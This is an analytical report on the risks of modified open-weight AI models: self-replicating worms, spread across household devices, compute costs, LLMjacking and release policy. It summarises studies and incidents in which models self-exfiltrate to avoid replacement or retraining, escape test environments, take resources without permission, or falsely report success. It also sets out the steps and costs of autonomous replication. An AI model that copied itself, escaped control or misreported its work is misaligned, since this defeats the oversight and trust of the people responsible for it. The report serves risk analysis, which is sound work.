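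Most tests of small models had found them poor at hacking. For example, the altered gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues tested in 2025 gave up early and misused its tools. Guan and colleagues think small models often reason well enough but lack detailed knowledge and lose track of what they have already found. Their software divided the work into phases, recorded discoveries and supplied technical information when the model needed it. If they are right, tests with basic agent software will underestimate what an operator can do with a small open-weight model.

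The worm installed a model only on machines with a suitable graphics processor, and copies on weaker machines sent their requests to those machines. The worm could therefore use devices that could never run a model, but its ability to plan depended on a smaller number of powerful computers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, calls it stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and its network had many security flaws. The review adds that ordinary measures, including patching, dividing a network into sealed sections and cancelling stolen passwords, still stop the spread. Against a worm that can adapt, defenders would have to apply these measures broadly and not just fix one flaw.

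### Household devices

A model that needs a data-centre graphics processor can run in relatively few places. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether cheap household electronics could serve instead. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year. Ordinary botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, already include millions of cheap television boxes and cameras.

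To spread this way, a model has to find a device, gain the right to run programs on it, transfer the weights, get the model running and repeat the process from there. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of these steps separately. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to large servers. It succeeded in 45% of attempts. When each generation passed notes to the next, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study.

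The researchers also bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a Google model with 26 billion weights across them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 20-word sentence takes over a minute.

The test of the complete sequence used eight simulated Android devices, each with a maintenance connection that required no password. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, was the only open-weight model that finished. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The smaller models made too many mistakes when stringing the steps together. They could ask a larger model for help, but according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* in Tom's Hardware, they didn't manage to do so usefully.

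GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on these devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a Llama model with 8 billion weights on each device instead of a copy of itself. Tom's Hardware points out that no model small enough to fit on the devices could complete the sequence. The study did not show a small model spreading by itself.

Small models can fail in basic ways. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes putting a model with one billion weights in charge of three devices in his house. It correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but then reported switching on a garage light that did not exist. His model was much smaller than those Anthropic tested, but an agent that reports success on an impossible task will also struggle to tell whether its copy works.

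#### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predicted that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Small models that spread by carrying their own weights might be possible soon after. As of early December, nobody appears to have reported a small model completing the test, so the forecast remains unconfirmed.

Even if the forecast comes true, it will mean less than some headlines implied. It is based on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, and a small model could match GLM-5.2's score on that index but still be worse at long, fiddly jobs on unfamiliar hardware. The test was also much easier than a real attack because all the devices were open.

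#### Slow growth

A model would spread across such devices far more slowly than a conventional worm, which can infect tens of thousands of machines within minutes. Anthropic estimated that at the speed of the television boxes, the 9-billion-weight model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new host, and the 26-billion-weight model would need 71 to 150 hours.

Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time, but the actual delay would be shorter because the copies would work simultaneously. One infected device would become two million after about 21 doublings, which would take about nine weeks if each took three days. This assumes that nobody removes any copies and that vulnerable devices remain easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to hold for that long.

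The result would be large but weak, since two million boxes would together supply about as much inference compute as 40 NVIDIA H100 chips. Criminals who want a botnet can already build one faster with ordinary malware. Tom's Hardware suggests that it would be more practical to use conventional code for routine work and a model for anything unexpected. A worm built this way would need far fewer copies of the model, and it might be a bigger problem for defenders than one that carries a model to every machine it infects.

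### What the tests leave out

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells hosted models and the study is about the dangers of open-weight ones. But its researchers published the main weaknesses of their work. Saxton quotes them as saying that the open connection makes the results an upper bound and that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

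The criticism that researchers planted the weaknesses applies to every test that involved a break-in. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked the defences a company would normally have, such as software that detects intruders or limits repeated requests. Each target also stored a login for the whole machine where an intruder could find it, which is rare in practice. A real attacker would usually need several more steps to get that far.

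The objection is weaker for household devices, because some cheap television boxes ship with the same maintenance connection open. The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected around two million devices, exploited this. The open connection in Anthropic's test is therefore realistic for some devices on the market, though not for well-made ones.

Air and colleagues told the agent which machine to attack. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable graphics processors and that current open-weight models can break into. Few servers on the public internet have such hardware, and the companies that own it usually have good reason to monitor it.

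Their timings suggest that this matters more than a low success rate. Installing a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that companies took a median of ten days to discover an intrusion. A copy that made back-to-back half-hour attempts for ten days could make 480, so the population would hold steady if only about one in 480 succeeded. This estimate is generous to the attacker, because owners may notice a busy graphics processor much sooner than a typical intrusion. The copy would also need to find 480 suitable machines, and nobody has tested whether a model can.

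Transferring the weights could also reveal a copy. The larger Qwen model is a file of about 119 gigabytes, and the transfer comes with other signs, such as new software for running models and heavy use of the graphics processor. All of this is routine in a data centre that trains or serves AI models. It would stand out far more in an accountant's office or a home, although most households don't monitor their networks. An agent may not have to send the file from an infected machine. Some of Palisade's agents, most often those running on Claude Opus 4.6, decided without any suggestion from the researchers to download the weights from Hugging Face, where they are available because the model is open-weight. A stolen model that its thief wanted to keep secret couldn't be downloaded this way.

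These omissions make the published success rates a poor guide to what would happen on the open internet. They do not account for the improvement, because the models that failed faced equally easy targets. An agent that can reliably install and restart a model now has fewer obstacles left than one from 2025.

### Paying for computers

An agent that could earn money could rent computers instead of breaking into them. According to Air and colleagues, renting a graphics processor that can run the smaller Qwen model costs $1 to $2 an hour. One copy would therefore need to earn roughly $700 to $1,400 a month to keep running, and twice that to pay for itself and a second copy.

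There is little evidence about whether models can do this by honest means, and it suggests that they are not very good at it. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of vending machines in Anthropic's offices. It chose suppliers, set prices and negotiated with customers, while people handled the stock and reviewed its purchases. In CBS News' late-2025 report *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, the head of the team said Claudius had lost quite a bit of money because employees kept tricking it. One employee talked it out of $200 by saying it had already promised him a discount. The team later added a second agent as chief executive to keep the business from failing.

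Models have become considerably stronger since then, and capable ones made a profit in most runs of the simulated vending business that *The Horizon Gap* describes. But the shop failed mainly because it gave in to customers, and a real market contains people who will exploit an inexperienced trader. An agent running a business without a human owner would attract many more such people.

A modified model might earn more through crime. The operators in the Symantec case wanted their agent to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's researchers mention a model that "scams people for compute credits" as another form autonomous replication could take. None of the published experiments described here follows an agent from its first fraud to a working copy on a computer it has paid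 for. RepliBench found that models are good at obtaining computing power, but this shows only that they can buy it once they have the means to pay.

A cloud company can also shut down an agent running on rented computers by closing its account for fraud or non-payment. The agent could spread its copies across several providers, but it would then need several accounts and convincing identities to open them. If it uses stolen computers, it doesn't have to pay a bill or sign a contract, but the owners can take the computers back without notice.

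Most operators don't need a modified model to cover its own costs. A criminal group with even a modest income can afford $1,400 a month and will pay it for a useful agent. An agent has to earn its own money only if it has lost its operator or its operator wanted it to be independent.

### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

In all the demonstrations of worms and copying chains above, the researchers told the agents to spread. The success rates therefore measure how often agents can spread when told to, but not whether they would try to without instructions.

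Air and colleagues summarise other researchers' tests for such a tendency. In one study from 2025, over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and came under pressure in their work. In another, some leading models tried to move their weights to an outside server after learning that a new model would replace them. Researchers also fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had the chance, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

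These behaviours appeared in situations that researchers built to provoke them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The difference suggests that the tendency depends on what a model has reason to protect. Claude 3 Opus seems to have acted to avoid becoming more obedient to harmful requests. A modified model that no longer refuses such requests would not have that motive, though it might acquire another from the goals its new owner gave it.

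A model may also seek money or computing power without trying to copy itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a December 2025 study by scientists linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. OpenAI's agents also took resources without permission in the Hugging Face break-in. Taking resources to install a copy of itself elsewhere would be a further step, useful to any agent that expects someone to interrupt its task.

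A missing tendency protects people from accidents with ordinary agents, but not from an operator who wants a worm and writes the instruction.

### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a model that sustains and copies itself outside a test. The autonomous agents that caused real damage in 2026 depended on computers that either the company testing them or their victims had set up to run AI. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

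A large population of copies would be hard to miss, since it would have to move huge files and take over many expensive machines, but a few copies on neglected servers could go unnoticed, particularly if they did nothing else. No one has enough evidence to estimate precisely how likely AI models are to spread autonomously. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told reporters that the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

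Agents that spread without copying model weights may appear first. Agents built with programs such as OpenClaw consist of a few small text files that describe their character and memory, plus public software that sends requests to whatever model is available. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that such an agent could spread by copying only those files, which is far easier than moving weights. It would depend more on outside resources, and a company that hosted its model could cut it off. But if the agent could switch to an open-weight model on someone else's server, no single company might be able to stop it.

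## What limits a modified model: computing power, the capability lag and stronger defenders

Anyone who runs a modified model needs computers with enough memory to hold it. The best open-weight models need expensive equipment that is hard to hide, and the models that fit on an ordinary computer are weaker. Open models are also several months behind the best closed ones, so defenders can often use a stronger model than an attacker has. Stealing one of the best closed models would remove that advantage, but the thief would still need computers that could run it.

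### How much memory a model needs

A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its fast memory. Each weight takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A common data-centre graphics processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18. The published file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, presumably because Moonshot kept some weights at higher precision, so it would need 20. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up only 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

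| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte processors at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and an agent on a long task processes a lot of text. Many of the largest models use only a small share of their weights for each token. This reduces the computation required but not the memory, since the next token may use different weights.

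An operator could leave the weights on an ordinary drive and read them as needed, but the model would be very slow. A fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second needs 200 seconds to read 1.4 terabytes of weights. Even if the model used only one weight in thirty for each token, it would take nearly two hours to write 1,000 tokens.

### Strong models are hard to hide

At the $1 to $2 an hour that Palisade's researchers quoted for one processor, 18 would cost between $13,000 and $26,000 a month. A successful criminal gang could afford that, but an agent that had to earn the money itself would find that much harder, given how badly the vending-machine business went.

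The equipment is also hard to hide. These processors draw about 700 watts each, so 18 of them use roughly as much electricity as ten American homes, not counting cooling. They need fast connections to one another, so an operator can't easily substitute hijacked machines in different cities. Most such equipment is in data centres, where the owner can see who is using it.

A small model is much easier to conceal because it can run on a gaming computer in a private house. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. But Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the models may be further behind in practice. The household-device experiments support this, since the small models had trouble with the full sequence.

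An operator therefore has to choose between strength and concealment, though the choice becomes easier over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs $20,000 a month today would cost $2,000 to $4,000 a month a year from now. Some of the fall comes from economic forces such as competition between sellers, which doesn't help an operator who owns the machines, but better chips and more efficient models do help. The study also found that much of the progress among the best models came from more expensive ones, so the best models may remain hard to hide even as last year's become easy to hide.

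### Whether computing power is the lasting barrier

Some people who study the spread of AI conclude that a lack of computing power will hold back dangerous groups for longer than secrecy will. A capable state can probably steal a leading model or build one, and anyone can download an open one. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, but few companies can make the processors needed to run them. On this view, an open release gives a small group the same model as a large company, but the company can run thousands of times as many agents and let each reason for longer.

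This argument works well for projects that need scale. An agent trying to gain power against opposition has to run continuously, probably in many copies, and each copy competes with paying customers for scarce processors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Computing power limits how many targets an operator can attack more than whether the operator can attack at all. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used advertised prices to estimate the cost of letting a model attack a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with $85 for two Claude models. On average, neither open-weight model finished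 the attack. Almost anyone could pay for one attempt, but attempts on 10,000 companies with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460,000.

Some harms need even less computing power. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon, and help when an experiment fails, needs only a few conversations with a model, which a shortage of processors would not prevent. The need for computing power is therefore a higher barrier to an independent, power-seeking system than to most of the other dangers of modified models.

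### Running a model on somebody else's machines

An operator can also steal computing power. In late September 2026 the Financial Times reported that hackers were doing this more often, according to ITHome's Chinese account, *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%*. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, described a marked rise in LLMjacking, a term security firms use for both selling stolen logins for hosted AI services and using other people's machines to run a model for free.

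Only the second helps someone who has a modified model. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site covering the same story, reports that criminal gangs and state-linked groups broke into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there, which gave them computing power without having to buy processors. In one case the intruders were a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States.

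Google's threat analysts described another case in September. An intruder took over part of a company's cloud account, built its own AI system there and requested a larger allowance of graphics processors. It then kept several large machines running at the company's expense, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. The intruder also switched on Google's hosted Gemini service, so the case is stronger evidence that outsiders can obtain processors this way than that they run downloaded weights on them.

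Much of the trade is in access to hosted models, so the developer can still ban the account. But the sums involved give an idea of how much computing power thieves can get. Victims' bills have exceeded $100,000 in a day and totaled as much as $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). At $10 an hour each, $100,000 would pay for about 400 processors for a day, enough to run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3. A thief might get fewer, because cloud companies limit how many processors each customer can use.

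Victims also notice bills this large. Thieves who mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines drain them slowly, but Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google's warning that stolen AI use can produce large charges within hours. Jet Night, a service that resells stolen access, has had several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled the stolen keys. But Hultquist pointed out that a company new to AI may think a sudden jump in its computing costs is normal.

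Criminals can run models on hijacked servers, so computing power is a weaker barrier than the price of processors implies. A criminal could probably run a large model this way for a weekend. A system that had to keep running for months would need to find new victims as the old ones discovered it, or use so little computing power that nobody noticed the charges.

### How far open models are behind

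Most modified models are built from open-weight models, so they start out weaker than the best closed ones. Researchers often express this gap in months. They take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that reached a similar score, and count the time between the two releases.

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open models were about three months behind in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or eight points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes two more recent estimates. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a guess for Kimi K3 in *On Kimi K3*, based on test results and early users' experiences.

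| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Zvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3 overall | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
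| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates of the lag are fairly consistent, at three to seven months, but they don't show it steadily shrinking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took UK AISI's result to mean that the gap was shrinking and that the balance between attackers and defenders was about to change. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, and the gap it measures in general ability had widened slightly by May. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure doesn't refute Clark, but it doesn't support his prediction either.

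Open models seem to be further behind on long tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking problems as a closed model released four months earlier. It only matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier on the simulated company network. UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short problems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong but generalise less well. If so, the lag is longest on the kind of work an autonomous system would have to do.

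#### The official test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. The assessment doesn't estimate the lag in months, but its results show how much a few months can matter. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 turned none.

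K3 did better on the simulated company network, where the attack takes 32 steps and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and on a real network each failed attempt could set off an alarm. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an operator wouldn't have needed to remove any refusals first.

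How much a lag in months matters also depends on how fast the best models are improving. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with two closed models, and warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat those jumps. If progress speeds up, as Zvi says it has, an open model can remain six months behind and still fall further short of the best closed ones.

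### What theft would change

Developers that publish their weights usually have models some months behind the best, but a thief could take the strongest model in the world, which would remove the lag at once.

This advantage would shrink as open models caught up, so the theft would be most dangerous in its first months. If open models are six months behind, a stolen copy of today's best closed model would be better than any free one for about six months, or longer if the thief took an unreleased model. To stay ahead after that, the thief would need to train the copy further or steal another model.

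UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An open release is usually announced, and two governments had tested K3 beforehand. A secret theft would end the preparation time without anyone but the thieves knowing.

A thief would still need enough computing power to run the stolen model. Zvi estimates that K3's 2.8 trillion weights would be at the upper end of the plausible size range for Claude Opus and near the bottom of the range for Claude Mythos. Anthropic has not published either model's size, but if he is right, running Mythos would take at least about as much memory as running K3. A state could easily provide that much. A small group that stole Mythos might have to rent or hijack a large cluster of processors, which investigators could look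 for.

### Whether stronger models can defend against weaker ones

Many researchers who study loss of control concentrate on the leading developers. They expect the most capable models to become dangerous first, and those models are in the developers' own data centres. Modified open models would be weaker, and people could use the stronger models against them. A well-behaved model could find software flaws before an attacker did, track down hijacked machines, and compete for the money and computers that a hostile system would need. On this view, keeping the most powerful developers' models under control helps even if other people are running dangerous ones.

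The argument depends on the strongest models being well behaved, and the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a leading developer, casts some doubt on that. It supports the view that loss of control is most likely to begin at leading developers, but also shows that their models can't yet be trusted automatically as the defence.

#### Attack may be easier than defence

A stronger model helps defenders only if they have time to fix the weaknesses it finds. Suppose defenders get a new ability L months before attackers and need D months to find and fix the weaknesses it exposes. If D is larger than L, they are vulnerable for D − L months. With a lag of six months, a software company that needs one month is safe, but a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment is vulnerable for six months. If a thief stole the model and removed the lag, the hospital would be vulnerable for all twelve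 months.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had already found and repaired the flaws, so a stronger model would not have solved this problem for them unless it also got the updates to users sooner.

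Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes openly releasing dangerous abilities, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. They may both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has expert staff who could adapt an open model during an emergency and most hospitals don't.

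Cost can also favour the attacker. Underground sellers offer access to leading models at discounts of up to 97%, according to ITHome, while the companies under attack pay full price. At the largest discount, a criminal can buy about 33 times as much use of a model as a defender with the same budget. Defenders as a group still have far more money and processors than criminals, but a small company defending itself may not.

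A better model gives defenders only limited help against some threats. An AI system might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients, while an attacker with a biological weapon would not have to wait for any of those steps.

#### Old weights can gain new abilities

The lag also describes a model only as it was when researchers tested it, and people can later make the same model more capable. Alibaba's 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions. About four months later, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples of long reasoning. The resulting model, s1, scored 59.6%, according to data that Epoch AI collected, and an updated version reached 63.6% less than two weeks after that.

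Nobody could have measured this improvement when Alibaba published the weights, because the method did not yet exist. A developer that finds a model too weak to be dangerous has tested it only with the methods available at the time. The worm built by Guan and colleagues got more from a small model by organising its work better, which suggests that even the software around a model can improve what it can do.

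This is a serious problem for deciding whether a release is safe, but a smaller one for the claim that stronger models can hold off weaker ones. New methods usually improve the latest models too, so an old open model can become more capable without catching up. New methods matter most for abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, that are about as dangerous even when somebody else has a better model.

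#### Surviving is harder than attacking once

An autonomous system trying to keep running has only part of the advantage that attackers have in a single attack. A thief needs to find one unguarded computer on one day, but a modified model that depends on hijacked machines has to avoid discovery every day while defenders with better models and more processors look for it. If defenders had a 5% chance of finding a given copy each day, the copy would have about a one in five chance of lasting a month. At 10% a day, that chance would fall to about one in 25.

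A system could make up for these losses by copying itself faster than defenders remove the copies. But every copy of a large model needs scarce processors, and a small model is more likely to make mistakes that expose it. Stronger defenders therefore protect better against a modified model that tries to keep running on stolen computers than against an operator who uses such a model to attack a hospital. They help less if the operator pays for the computers and runs the model in a country whose authorities don't intervene.

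## What developers and governments can still decide

Once a model's weights are published or stolen, nobody can take them back, although defenders can still limit what a modified copy does. The most important decisions therefore come earlier, when a developer chooses whether to publish the weights, what to test first and how well to guard them. Governments can shape those choices by law. After a release or theft, governments can act only on the people who run the copies, the companies that supply the computers and the targets the copies might attack.

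Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes several from 2026. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Such warnings help only if people act on them in time. Two months later, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could still turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks before users had the updates.

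### Testing the model an attacker would have

A release test that examines only the model as its developer trained it will underestimate the danger, because someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars. In a better test, the testers start with a version that doesn't refuse requests, give it good tools and agent software, and train it on dangerous tasks with as much money and skill as a plausible attacker would have. OpenAI did much of this with gpt-oss.

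The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes this kind of testing. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Those who sign it agree to test their models as skillfully as likely misusers would and to check whether safeguards survive fine-tuning attacks. They must also consider loss of control, which the code links to self-replication and power-seeking, two behaviors that OpenAI's gpt-oss study did not test for.

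The code also calls for a safety margin, partly because a model may become more capable after the test. Suppose a developer has decided not to publish any model that scores T or more on a test of dangerous ability. If the altered model scores M, and later methods could add m points, the developer should publish only if

M + m < T

Nobody knows in advance how large the margin m needs to be. About four months after a Qwen model was released, researchers turned it into s1, which scored more than ten points higher on difficult science questions. A margin of two or three points would therefore probably be too small. Hosted models can have a smaller margin because their developers can patch or withdraw them.

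Tests of ability can also miss how a model behaves. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. A developer that looked only at K3's scores on hacking problems would not have learned about the breakout.

Companies that plan to keep a model hosted also have reason to run the same tests, because the tests are the best guide to what a thief could do with the model.

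### Judging a release by what it adds

Developers often defend a release by pointing to what people can already do with other models and tools. What matters on this view is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to judge a single release. If anyone can download a more dangerous model, withholding a weaker one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of hacking, and a score of 75 would be dangerous. If each developer allows itself to exceed the current best by five points, the fifth release can reach 75 without anyone breaking the rule.

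The answer also depends on which models a developer counts as available. Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by saying other advanced models were better at finding flaws. If those include hosted models, the comparison is too generous to K3.1 Pro, because a host can refuse requests and ban users. Compared with open models alone, the model added to what an attacker could download.

The EU code partly prevents developers from justifying a long series of small increases by comparison alone. A developer can skip some work if its new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model", but the reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out.

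However, the code's security rules don't require a developer to guard a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, so each stronger open release exempts more closed models. This makes sense if the open model is better at everything, but less sense if only the open model's developer filtered out hacking material. The closed model could then be worse overall and still be more useful to steal.

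A rising baseline does less harm if defenders catch up between releases. Slow defenders, such as hospitals with old equipment, will fall further behind with each release. A fixed ceiling on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but only if every developer able to exceed it accepted it. After a single release above the ceiling, other developers could again argue that their own models added little to what was already available.

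### Legal duties to guard weights

Developers who sign the EU code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This standard roughly matches RAND's level 3. Developers must also plan for any other attackers they expect, which could include states for the strongest models. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

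California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. Developers have to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report a theft by a spy agency if it had not yet hurt anyone. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

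These laws apply to different companies because they set different thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The strictest EU rules generally apply above 10²⁵ operations, while both state laws start at 10²⁶. The heaviest duties in the state laws, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations as of October 2026. The developers of the leading Chinese open-weight models can therefore be subject to the EU's strictest rules but not to either state law.

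Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the EU's strictest rules, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, but developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

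In July 2026 the American debate turned to whether the government should restrict open-weight models at all. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and Axios reported on 20 July that officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. According to PPC Land's summary of that report, other officials had blocked the earlier proposals because they feared stifling innovation.

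Four days later, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small companies and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own or paying a leading developer for every task. Competition keeps prices down, and customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights it has published, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses a company has missed. They also describe a market with a few closed models as fragile, because many people would depend on each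 one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that a ban on Chinese models would stop legitimate American businesses from using them, but that these businesses are not the likely attackers. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models, which it could do without publishing any weights.

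Amodei proposed restricting sales of advanced chips to China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). He disputed the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a defence against a biological weapon could take years to mount.

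Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, and many other signatories build products on those models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. But OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, signed the letter, so a company's products don't fully predict its position.

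The signatories are right that access to model weights helps research. Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment and tamper resistance comes from experiments that outsiders could run only because they had the weights. But so far, this work has been more successful at finding weaknesses in safeguards than at developing better ones.

The strength of the defence argument depends on the threat. When the safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the break-in, its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

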